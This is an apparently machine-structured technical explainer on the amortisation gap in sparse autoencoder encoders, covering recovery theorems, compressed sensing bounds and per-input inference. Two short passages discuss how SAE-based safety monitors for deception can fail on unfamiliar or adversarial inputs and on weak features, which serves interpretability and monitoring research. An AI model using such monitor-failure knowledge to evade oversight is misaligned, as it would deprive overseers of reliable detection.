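# The amortisation gap in sparse autoencoder encoders and failure on unfamiliar inputs

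## What is the amortisation gap in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. Its encoder takes an internal state and outputs a short list of parts with an amount for each. Its decoder adds the parts back together to rebuild the state. Sparse coding, the older family of methods that sparse autoencoders come from, finds the best list by solving a separate optimisation problem for every input, whereas an encoder computes its list in one pass. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's list and the best list possible with the same set of parts.

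"Amortisation" is a term from bookkeeping, where it means spreading a cost over time. Here, it means that training an encoder takes a lot of computation once, but the encoder can then process many inputs with little computation for each. This saving matters at the scale on which researchers use sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million parts on internal states of OpenAI's GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text.

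### Features, superposition and the dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. It has a few hundred entries in a small model and several thousand in a large one. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning.

Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that a network represents each feature, roughly a property of the input, as its own direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this view, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple demonstration. The researchers had GPT-4 draw an elephant, a pink ball, and the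 two together, then passed all three pictures through an image network. The activation for the joint picture was close to the sum of the activations for the separate ones. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave the same result, and over ten further examples the effect was statistically significant in the activations but not in the raw pixels.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, activating one feature looks like faint activity in others, which is called interference. Sparsity reduces interference because features that are rarely active are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network in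 which five features had to share two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks.

To undo superposition, we can collect the feature directions as the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary. Each column is an atom. An activation x is then approximately Dz, where z lists how much of each atom x contains. Most entries of z are zero, so z is a sparse code. The positions of its non-zero entries are its support, and their number is its L0. Because D has more columns than rows, infinitely many codes produce the same activation (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Probing,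 Start Coding*). The usual rule for choosing among codes is to prefer one that rebuilds x well with few non-zero entries.

### Encoder and decoder

In the standard design, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, lay out, the encoder computes

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

and the decoder computes x̂ = Dz + c, where z = f(x), x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and b and c are constant offsets. W has one row per atom, so Wx + b gives each atom a score, and σ turns the scores into a sparse code. Three choices of σ are common:

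- ReLU replaces negative scores with zero.
- JumpReLU replaces every score below a learned threshold with zero and leaves higher scores unchanged.
- TopK keeps the k highest scores and replaces the others with zero.

Interference gives absent features small positive scores, which ReLU keeps. Lowering the bias b removes them but also lowers the scores of features that are present. JumpReLU and TopK instead set scores below a threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged, which separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating its size.

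Training adjusts W, b, D and c together to reduce reconstruction error while keeping codes sparse. It produces a dictionary, stored in D, and a fast rule for computing codes, stored in W and b. The rule is not guaranteed to find the best codes for that dictionary.

### The objective gap

Now hold D fixed and set the encoder aside. For a single activation x, with the decoder's offset c already subtracted, the sparse inference problem is to find the code z that minimises

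Q(z; x, D) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets how much extra reconstruction error is acceptable for a given reduction in ‖z‖₁. The fixed-L0 version drops the penalty and minimises ‖x − Dz‖² over codes with at most k non-zero entries, so it is the natural counterpart of a TopK encoder.

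O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the term "amortisation gap" to sparse autoencoders, and Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, write it as a formula. In the notation above:

objective gap = Q(f(x); x, D) − min_z Q(z; x, D)

The objective gap cannot be negative, because the minimum is taken over all possible codes, including the encoder's own. It can stay above zero however long training lasts. O'Neill and colleagues prove that, under superposition, an encoder of the standard form must fail to recover some sparse codes optimally.

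A two-dimensional example makes the quantities concrete. Let the dictionary have three atoms, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Let x = (0.6, 0.8), which lies exactly along d₃, and let λ = 0.1. Take a ReLU encoder whose rows in W are the atoms themselves and whose offsets are all −0.5. The scores come to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. All are positive, so the code is (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), which rebuilds x as (0.4, 0.7) and has a Q of 0.115. The minimum of Q is 0.095, at the code (0, 0, 0.9). The objective gap is only 0.02, yet the encoder's code has three active features and the optimal code has one. (A TopK encoder with k = 1 and no offset would return (0, 0, 1) and leave no gap in the fixed-L0 problem, so the gap depends on the encoder as well as on the input.)

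The ReLU encoder went wrong because it scored d₁ and d₂ on their overlap with x without accounting for how much of x the atom d₃ already explains. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical term "explaining away" for this missing step and illustrates it with wet grass. Rain or a sprinkler could have made the grass wet. A wet roof suggests that it rained, which makes the sprinkler a less likely cause, even though the grass is as wet as before.

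Measuring the objective gap on a real model requires an objective that suits the encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU encoders with a penalty on L0, which ignores the size of coefficients, so a Q that contains ‖z‖₁ will make such an encoder look worse than it is. Comparing codes at equal L0 avoids this problem. A measured gap is a lower bound because solvers may stop short of the true minimum, especially in the fixed-L0 version, where an exact answer can require a search through combinations of atoms.

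*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one such measurement for an autoencoder with sparsely connected weights. On held-out activations, the trained encoder agreed on about 82% of the atoms with orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that solves for each input separately. Recomputing the coefficients by least squares lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024 but was 2.6 times slower. An encoder can therefore lose quality both through the atoms it chooses and through the coefficients it assigns to them.

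### The recovery gap

Someone who wants to understand a model cares less about Q than about whether the code contains the right features. In synthetic experiments, researchers build the data, so they know the true code and can measure how close any other code is to it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues define the amortisation gap as the difference in how accurately an encoder and a per-input method recover the true code. A common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, researchers match recovered coefficients one-to-one with true ones, correlate each pair over many inputs, and average the results. A perfect score is 1. The recovery gap is the per-input method's score minus the encoder's on the same dictionary, so it is negative when the encoder scores higher.

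In the example, suppose that x = (0.6, 0.8) arose from d₁ at strength 0.6 and d₂ at strength 0.8, with d₃ inactive. The activation is unchanged, so the encoder's code and the minimiser of Q, (0, 0, 0.9), are also unchanged. But the minimiser now misses both active features and includes an inactive one, while the encoder's code at least gives d₁ and d₂ some weight. The true code has a Q of 0.14, worse than both other codes. Because two features can be active together, we cannot tell from x alone which account of its origin is right. If only one feature could ever be active at a time, x would determine the code, since no two of the atoms are parallel.

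A lower Q need not mean a truer code, for reasons besides ambiguity. The ‖z‖₁ penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, as Gao and colleagues note. When only d₃ was active, at strength 1, the minimiser returned 0.9. Gao and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited atoms and an L0 of 1 could rebuild every activation perfectly, by having an atom wherever an activation might fall. Its score would be excellent, but its codes would show no structure.

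In Mencattini and colleagues' probabilistic account, minimising Q is equivalent to finding the most probable code if reconstruction noise is Gaussian and codes follow a particular prior in which the codes of different tokens, or of different image patches, are independent. That assumption is false for images because objects extend over neighbouring patches. When they trained autoencoders with a prior that links neighbouring patches, recovery of known concepts improved in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On a real vision model, the features also matched concepts better, even though reconstruction got somewhat worse. The new prior affected the dictionary as well as the codes, so these results do not isolate the effect of inference.

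Nobody knows the true code for a real language model, and researchers haven't settled what would count as one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and didn't firmly commit to any of them. Researchers therefore measure recovery gaps on synthetic data. On real models, they measure the objective gap or use indirect tests, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the codes.

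### Four sources of failure

A wrong reading from a sparse autoencoder can have any of four causes. The first is encoder error, which is the amortisation gap: the encoder produces a poor code even though the dictionary is good. The second is a misdirected atom, which points away from the feature it stands for. The third is a missing atom, which means the dictionary has no direction for a feature that the model uses. The second and third together make up dictionary error. The fourth is an objective that fails to pick out the model's own features, as when d₃ displaced d₁ and d₂ above. The table shows all four for the same activation, x = (0.6, 0.8), and the same λ.

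| Source of failure | Learned dictionary | True code | Code that minimises Q | Effect of per-input inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder error | Correct | d₃ at 1 | d₃ at 0.9 | Removes the encoder's false d₁ and d₂ |
| Misdirected atom | d₃ points to (0.8, 0.6) | d₃ at 1 | d₂ at 0.29, d₃ at 0.69 | Leaves a false d₂ |
| Missing atom | No d₃ | d₃ at 1 | d₁ at 0.5, d₂ at 0.7 | Leaves two false features and no sign of the true one |
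| Unsuitable objective | Correct | d₁ at 0.6, d₂ at 0.8 | d₃ at 0.9 | Moves the code away from the truth |

Per-input inference corrects only encoder error. With the misdirected or the missing atom, the solver still returns a wrong code even though it reaches the exact minimum of Q. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mistake, because in both cases the reconstructed activation is closer to x than the one the ReLU encoder produced with the correct dictionary.

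Researchers can test whether the encoder is at fault with inference-time optimisation, which keeps a trained dictionary but replaces its encoder with a per-input solver. If recovery improves, the encoder was at fault. If Q falls but recovery does not improve, the problem is in the dictionary or the objective. With synthetic data, researchers can also give the solver the true dictionary, called the oracle dictionary, and measure how much of the failure disappears. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran both tests and attribute the failure mainly to the dictionary.

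The causes are harder to separate during training. Vafaii and colleagues point out that each update to the dictionary depends on the codes inferred so far, so inference errors can damage the atoms, which then limit what inference can recover. If an atom points in the wrong direction after training, encoder error during training may be the cause, and using a better solver afterwards won't correct the atom.

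### Where the term comes from

Amortised inference predates its use in interpretability. In *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018), Marino, Yue and Mandt trace learned inference models to 1995 work by Peter Dayan and colleagues, and credit the word "amortized" to a 2014 paper by Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman. The idea became widespread with the variational autoencoder, a generative model that explains each input using hidden variables. Its encoder predicts a probability distribution over those variables instead of fitting one separately for each input.

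In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) divided the resulting loss into two parts. The approximation gap arises when the family of distributions is too simple to contain the right answer. The amortisation gap arises when the encoder does not find the best distribution in that family. They measured it by optimising the distribution for each input and comparing the result with the encoder's output. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two gaps were nearly equal, at 1.43 and 1.34 nats (a unit of log-likelihood). On a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the amortisation gap was 37.47 of 52.22 nats. A sparse autoencoder returns a single code rather than a distribution, so only the amortisation gap applies to it.

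Marino and colleagues plotted the effect for a model with two hidden variables. The encoder landed near the optimum in one step, while gradient ascent took many steps but ended closer. O'Neill and colleagues took the term "amortisation gap" from this work.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The figures from Cremer and colleagues come from training data, so they don't reflect any effect of new inputs. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST until it overfitted and its scores on test images worsened. When they kept the decoder and refitted the encoder to the test images, most of the deterioration vanished, so the encoder had overfitted far more than the decoder. A more powerful encoder may not fix this, since an over-expressive one generalises worse, according to *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018).

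Training chooses W and b for their average performance on the training activations. It corrects errors where those activations are plentiful, because errors there add a lot to the loss, but the loss does not directly constrain what f returns where there are none. An encoder can also come to depend on regularities that hold only in the training data. If two features always occur together there, the encoder can treat evidence for one as evidence for the other, and will then make errors on inputs that contain only one of them. A per-input solver has no training distribution, so given x, D and λ, it performs the same minimisation whether x is common or unusual.

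Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that the gap in variational autoencoders was larger for images from a different dataset, as expected. They fixed the decoder and measured how much each image's score rose when they optimised inference for that image alone, which amounts to an amortisation gap for a single input. The rise differed enough between datasets to detect unfamiliar images. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, the model's own likelihood was worse than chance at flagging handwritten digits, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.165, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the rise in score instead gave 0.999. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers, the figures were 0.161 and 0.876. Because these image models differ in kind from sparse autoencoders, the result makes a widening gap in sparse autoencoders plausible but doesn't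 establish it.

A solver also still depends partly on training data, because D was learned in training and λ or k was usually chosen there too. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the decoder reconstructed unfamiliar images surprisingly well, so better inference could help. A sparse dictionary is not guaranteed to do the same. If an unfamiliar input contains features that have no atoms in the dictionary, the solver can only return the best combination of atoms that represent other features.

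A safety monitor might raise an alarm when the coefficients of atoms linked to deception or dangerous content pass a threshold. Its encoder is most reliable on ordinary text, where there is little to catch. The inputs that matter most are less familiar, because attackers write prompts that developers did not anticipate and models meet situations that no training text described. The behaviour in question is also rare, which weakens the dictionary, since Vafaii and colleagues show that ordinary gradient training is slow to learn atoms for features that seldom occur. Encoder error and dictionary error are therefore both likely to be large on the inputs where a missed detection would do the most harm, and per-input inference can correct only the encoder error.

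## Why can a one-pass encoder not recover every sparse code?

A standard encoder cannot recover some sparse codes, whatever its weights are. To distinguish this limit from ambiguity, where no method could find the code, we need to know when an activation determines its sparse code. We can work this out using results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that studies how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements.

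### When an activation determines its code

Suppose an activation x has n dimensions, the dictionary D has N > n atoms, and at most k features are active. Infinitely many codes z satisfy x = Dz, but only one of them may have k or fewer non-zero entries.

Whether there is only one depends on the dictionary. A standard sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property. D has this property at order s, with constant δ, if every code h with at most s non-zero entries satisfies

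(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

In words, D changes the squared length of a sparse code by at most a fraction δ. The relevant order is 2k, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain, because the difference between two codes with k non-zero entries each has at most 2k non-zero entries. If two such codes z and z′ produced the same activation, D(z − z′) would be zero. If δ is below 1, the left-hand inequality then implies that z − z′ must also be zero, so the two codes are the same.

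Knowing that a code is unique doesn't tell us how to find it. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active features from a million, so we can't try them all. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a 2008 result by Emmanuel Candès that avoids this search. If δ at order 2k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, then minimising ‖z‖₁ among all codes with Dz = x finds the sparse code exactly, and a small amount of noise in x causes only a small error in z.

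About k·log(N/k) dimensions are enough when the dictionary D is random. For any one set of 2k atoms, the chance that D badly distorts the codes that use only those atoms falls exponentially as the number of dimensions n grows. The chance that D fails on at least one set is at most the sum of the chances for the individual sets. That sum is small once n exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the number of sets, which is roughly proportional to k·log(N/k). The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of features N, but almost proportionally with the number of active features k.

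### The theorem and its proof

O'Neill and colleagues proved in a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning paper that a standard encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing can. Their theorem covers all codes with up to k non-zero entries, where k is at least 2, and assumes that D has the restricted isometry property and that n is at least k·log(N/k) but less than N. Under these conditions, an encoder made of one linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortisation gap, which here means that a solver could exactly recover some code that the encoder cannot.

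The proof uses a ReLU encoder without offsets, whose scores are Wx = WDz. Let G = WD, an N-by-N matrix whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the score for feature i. The argument below is for positive coefficients.

1. D squeezes every code into n dimensions, so G has rank at most n, which is less than N.
2. Activate feature i alone, at strength a. Its score is aGᵢᵢ, which must equal a, so Gᵢᵢ = 1. The other scores must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes them.
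3. Activate feature i at strength a and feature j at strength a′. The score for i is now a + a′Gᵢⱼ. It must still equal a, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
4. Repeat this for every pair. All entries off the diagonal are zero, so G is the identity matrix, which has rank N. This contradicts the first step.

The argument depends mainly on the third step. When features appear one at a time, negative interference is harmless, because ReLU sets an absent feature's negative score to zero, which is the correct value. When two features appear together, this interference lowers the score of a feature that is present. The theorem might not apply to a dictionary whose features never occurred together.

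### Three atoms in a plane

The smallest case has three features in two dimensions, with up to two active at once. The atoms are unit vectors at 120° to one another, so any two have an inner product of −0.5. The encoder is tied, meaning the rows of W are the atoms themselves, and it uses ReLU with no offsets. If only d₁ is active, at strength a, the scores are a, −0.5a and −0.5a, and ReLU returns exactly the right code.

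Now let the true code be (1, 0.4, 0). The scores are

- for d₁, 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8
- for d₂, 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1
- for d₃, −0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.7

ReLU returns (0.8, 0, 0). The encoder has missed the second feature and understated the first by a fifth.

The activation still contains everything needed to recover the code. If d₁ and d₂ are the active pair, with strengths u and v, then u − 0.5v = 0.8 and v − 0.5u = −0.1. The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0.4. A solver can also tell that this is the right pair, because the other two pairs fit x only with negative coefficients. (Three atoms in a plane are too crowded for the restricted isometry property at order 2k, so here the code is unique only because its coefficients cannot be negative.)

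Adding an offset does not fix the encoder. An offset of more than 0.1 to the score for d₂ would recover the second feature. But when d₁ is active alone at strength 0.1, the score for d₂ is −0.05, so the same offset would raise it above zero and the encoder would activate a feature that is absent.

### Offsets, TopK and JumpReLU

O'Neill and colleagues state that their theorem generalises to encoders with offsets, but prove it only for encoders without them. In their experiments, offsets had no statistically significant effect on the autoencoder's scores. The extension below, to offsets and to the other two common encoders, is my own.

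Assume that each coefficient can vary independently over some range and that every pair of features occurs together in some allowed code. Take an allowed support that contains feature i. If recovery is exact, feature i must survive the cut-off, and ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all pass surviving scores through unchanged. The score must therefore equal the coefficient:

zᵢ = bᵢ + Gᵢᵢzᵢ + (the sum of Gᵢⱼzⱼ over the other active features j)

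If zⱼ changes while the other coefficients stay fixed, the left-hand side stays the same, so Gᵢⱼ must be zero. If only zᵢ changes, Gᵢᵢ must be 1. Since every pair occurs together somewhere, G must again be the identity matrix, which is impossible because its rank is too low. The decoder's offset c doesn't change this, because it only adds a constant to each score, which b can cancel.

The theorem therefore also applies to JumpReLU and TopK, though they may fail on fewer codes. The argument assumes that the encoder must recover the exact coefficients. If an encoder found the right support but the wrong values, a least-squares step on that support could correct the values. The rank argument does not settle whether one pass can find the support.

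### How many dimensions approximate recovery takes

Someone reading features from a model would usually accept small errors rather than require exact recovery. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out what one linear map can do if every coefficient may be off by up to ε. G then only needs to be close to the identity. When k features are active, the total interference in each score must be less than ε.

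Random atoms keep the error in every score below ε once their overlaps are all below ε/k, which takes about k²·log N dimensions. Garg and colleagues also proved that no choice of encoder W and dictionary D can manage with far fewer. The matrix WD must be close to the identity, which requires high rank, so with too few dimensions some score receives interference above ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and activating them together pushes the error past ε. The resulting lower bound on the number of dimensions grows as (k²/log k)·log(N/k), whether or not the encoder's rows match the atoms.

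Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once, and get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

The figures show how differently the two formulas grow, but they leave out the constants in both bounds, so they are not thresholds for a real model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the lower bound requires k to be at most of the order of log N. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so the proof may not cover 100 active features.

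Garg and colleagues considered recovering only the support, for features that are either on or off. They showed that the near-quadratic growth in k remains even if the encoder adds an offset to each score and applies a function that never gives a higher score a lower output. This result covers ReLU and JumpReLU, but not TopK, whose cut-off depends on all the scores.

### Typical codes are easier

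These impossibility results concern encoders that must handle every allowed code. Two older papers prove that a single layer can find the support of most codes, and O'Neill and colleagues show that neither contradicts the impossibility results.

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, studied a ReLU layer whose weights are already close to the true dictionary. They set the offset to subtract about twice the interference expected from k active features, so an absent feature activates only if its interference exceeds that amount. If coefficients lie between a and b and have mean m, the chance of this is at most exp(−2km²/(b − a)²), which shrinks as k grows. Features that are present must also be strong enough to stay positive after the subtraction, so k times the largest overlap between atoms has to stay small. In the paper's simulations, codes had at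 most about two active features, even with 4,096 atoms.

In the second result, from *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) show that a thresholding encoder close to the true dictionary recovers the support with high probability for k up to n/log n when coefficients can be positive or negative and have mean zero, because interference from such coefficients tends to cancel. When coefficients cannot be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders, the proof allows far fewer active features and requires overlaps that shrink as k grows. Nguyen and colleagues call this condition "rather restrictive" and suggest that it may be a limitation of their analysis.

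A rough calculation shows why typical codes are much easier to recover than the worst ones. Two random unit vectors in n dimensions overlap by about 1/√n, with either sign. In the worst case, k active features all interfere in the same direction and contribute k/√n. Usually the signs are mixed, so the total is nearer √(k/n). Keeping interference below ε therefore takes about k²/ε² dimensions in the worst case and about k/ε² in the typical case, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the number of features.

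Vompa gives a bound for the typical case, where the support is fixed in advance, the dictionary is random and there is no noise. In that case, (2k/ε²)·ln(2N/p) dimensions are enough to keep every coefficient's error below ε with probability at least 1 − p. This number grows with k in the same way as the number needed for nonlinear recovery, but the constant is larger. For a million features (N) with 100 active (k), ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions.

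That bound is conservative, so a direct estimate for 4,096 dimensions is more useful. With random atoms and 100 features active at strength 1, interference gives each absent feature's score a standard deviation of about 0.16. The weakest active feature would typically score about 0.6. Among a million absent features, roughly 50 would score higher, so no cut-off could separate present from absent. At these sizes, a tied one-pass encoder fails even on ordinary codes. With 10 active features instead of 100, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and a cut-off easily separates the two groups.

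A high-probability guarantee holds only for the distribution of codes it assumes. Once the dictionary is fixed, interference adds up for some supports, and the guarantee no longer applies if unfamiliar inputs contain those supports more often.

### Coherence and unequal strengths

The calculation above gave every active feature the same strength. One-pass encoders do worse when strengths differ, and a textbook pair of guarantees shows by how much. Both use the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, give both conditions. Without noise, each method is guaranteed to find the true support if the number of active features k satisfies

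- one-step thresholding: k < ½(1 + r/μ)
- orthogonal matching pursuit: k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Here r is the size of the weakest active coefficient divided by that of the strongest. One-step thresholding, like a tied encoder, scores each atom by its inner product with x and keeps the high scores.

The thresholding condition follows from two worst cases. Let the strongest coefficient be 1 and the weakest r. Interference from the other k − 1 active features can lower the weakest one's score to r − (k − 1)μ. Interference from all k active features can raise an absent feature's score to kμ. A cut-off between these two scores exists if r − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above.

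Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses one atom at a time and removes what the chosen atoms explain before it chooses the next. At each step, it only has to rank one active atom above every absent one, and the atom for the strongest remaining feature is enough. Weak features are chosen after the strong ones have been removed, so the recovery condition does not depend on r. Tropp proved a sufficient condition for this method in *Greed is Good*. Herzet, Soussen and colleagues (2012) quote it in the equivalent form μ < 1/(2k − 1) in *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS*.

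Suppose that μ is 0.05 and the weakest active feature is a fifth as strong as the strongest. The guarantee for thresholding then requires k < 2.5, so it covers up to 2 active features, while the guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit requires k < 10.5 and covers up to 10. Unequal strengths can even help orthogonal matching pursuit. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS* (2014) shows that the method's condition weakens towards μ < 1/k when the coefficients decay steeply, which would allow up to 19 features at μ = 0.05.

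The dependence on r is worrying for safety monitoring because a one-pass encoder is most likely to miss weak features among strong ones, such as a faint sign of deception in an activation dominated by topic and grammar.

The guarantees for both methods are conservative. When atoms far outnumber dimensions, coherence cannot fall much below 1/√n, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. At that coherence, orthogonal matching pursuit is guaranteed to work for at most 32 active features, although it may well succeed with more. The thresholding condition also assumes a tied encoder, but a trained encoder can learn rows that differ from its atoms and reduce interference. Even when thresholding finds the right support, its coefficients are only approximate, because it omits the least-squares step that would remove the interference from them.

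### Tests with known answers

The theorem proves that a gap exists but does not give its size for a trained encoder. O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They compared the standard encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which also computes its code in one pass but has a hidden layer, so the theorem does not apply to it.

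In the first test, both networks were trained directly on the true codes, so the dictionary played no part. The MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder's. The gap was slightly larger when the test was repeated with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 samples. Both settings suit the question because their dimensions, 8 and 200, should be enough for a solver but too few for a linear method to work well. Ignoring constants, a solver needs k·log(N/k) dimensions, which is about 5 in the small setting and 78 in the large one, while the formula for linear recovery gives about 14 and 520.

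The second test used the true dictionary, held fixed, and trained the encoders only to reconstruct the activations. This is closer to how a sparse autoencoder learns, because the true codes aren't available in training. The MLP's MCC was nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's. Inference-time optimisation, which started from the standard encoder's codes and improved them for each input, scored highest. All the methods used the same correct dictionary, so the difference must come from inference.

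| Setting | What the researchers supplied | Result in MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features, 8 dimensions, 3 active | True codes | MLP about 0.1 above the standard encoder |
| 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active | True codes | Gap slightly larger than in the small setting |
| 16 features, 8 dimensions, 3 active | True dictionary | MLP nearly 10% above the standard encoder; inference-time optimisation highest |

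When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, the standard encoder, the MLP and inference-time optimisation reached similar scores. Sparse coding, which solved for the codes throughout training, achieved an MCC more than 10% higher than the others. A better solver thus helped when the dictionary was already good, but did little when a standard encoder had helped to learn it. The small setting has only 16 features, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their basic version of inference-time optimisation may understate what the method can do.

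### Do language models store features this densely?

The limits matter in practice only if models pack features more tightly than one pass can separate, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Garg and colleagues quote an argument from Elhage and colleagues that a typical layer is itself a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, so the next layer can pick out a linearly accessible feature in a single step. If a model needs its features to be linearly accessible, training should keep interference between them low, and a one-pass encoder could read them too. On this view, a stronger encoder might even find features that the model never uses.

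O'Neill and colleagues consider that worry too restrictive, because activations emerge from many rounds of computation. They report that an MLP encoder found more interpretable features in the language model GPT-2. Vompa adds that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can provably carry out iterative sparse inference over several layers, so they could use features that no single layer can read. The proof does not show that trained models do this.

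The argument from the next layer is also weakest for rare combinations of features. Training reduces interference that hurts the model's accuracy, but interference in a combination that almost never occurs has almost no effect on accuracy. A model could therefore keep its common features easy to read in one pass while leaving unusual combinations hard to separate.

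## How do per-input methods find a sparse code?

Per-input methods overcome the limits of a single pass by refining the code repeatedly. They compute a code, calculate the residual r = x − Dz, which is the part of the activation the code fails to explain, and use the residual to improve the code.

One example shows how the methods differ. Take three atoms of unit length, d₁, d₂ and d₃, where every pair has an inner product of 0.5. Let x = 2d₁ + d₂, so the true code is (2, 1, 0). A tied encoder without offsets scores each atom by its inner product with x:

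- d₁ scores 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5
- d₂ scores 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2
- d₃ scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

The third atom is absent from x but still scores 1.5. A TopK encoder with k = 2 would discard it and return (2.5, 2, 0). The support is right, but the squared reconstruction error is 1.75, a quarter of the squared length of x.

These atoms are linearly independent, not overcomplete, so a one-pass encoder with better weights could recover every code exactly. Its row for d₁ would be 1.5d₁ − 0.5d₂ − 0.5d₃, and the other rows follow the same pattern. The example therefore shows how the methods behave but does not illustrate the impossibility theorem.

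### Why exact L0 inference is intractable

With k = 2, we can solve the fixed-L0 problem for the example by trying all three pairs of atoms. Fitting d₁ and d₂ by least squares leaves no error, while fitting d₁ and d₃ leaves a squared error of 0.67, and fitting d₂ and d₃ leaves 2.67. A real dictionary has far too many combinations to try.

No known shortcut works for every dictionary, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for all cases would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other search problems that have resisted them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (2019) traces the standard proofs to a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. The puzzle supplies 3q objects and a list of sets, each containing three of the objects. The task is to decide whether some q of the sets contain every object exactly once. We can rewrite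 any such puzzle as a sparse coding problem:

1. Give each object its own dimension.
2. Turn each set into an atom with equal positive entries in its three dimensions and zeros elsewhere.
3. Let x have a 1 in every dimension, and allow at most q active atoms.

The q atoms can cover all 3q dimensions only if no two of them overlap, so a code that rebuilds x perfectly exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. All the coefficients in such a code are positive, so the problem stays hard when codes cannot be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders. It also stays hard if we accept an error of up to, say, twice the minimum, because twice the minimum is still zero when a perfect code exists.

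Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in the worst case, but Tropp shows that the coherence condition that guarantees orthogonal matching pursuit succeeds also guarantees that minimising ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x finds the sparsest code. Trained dictionaries are not guaranteed to meet this condition, so the "optimal" code that a paper on sparse autoencoders compares with an encoder's output usually comes from an approximate method. Greedy methods keep the L0 problem but explore only a few supports, while methods based on the ℓ₁ penalty solve an easier problem instead.

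### Matching pursuit

Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, present matching pursuit as a way to compute a good but suboptimal code. It adds one atom at a time:

1. Set z = 0 and r = x.
2. Compute g = Dᵀr, the inner product of every atom with the residual.
3. Choose the atom i for which |gᵢ| is largest.
4. Add gᵢ to zᵢ, and subtract gᵢdᵢ from r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the code has k atoms or the residual is small enough.

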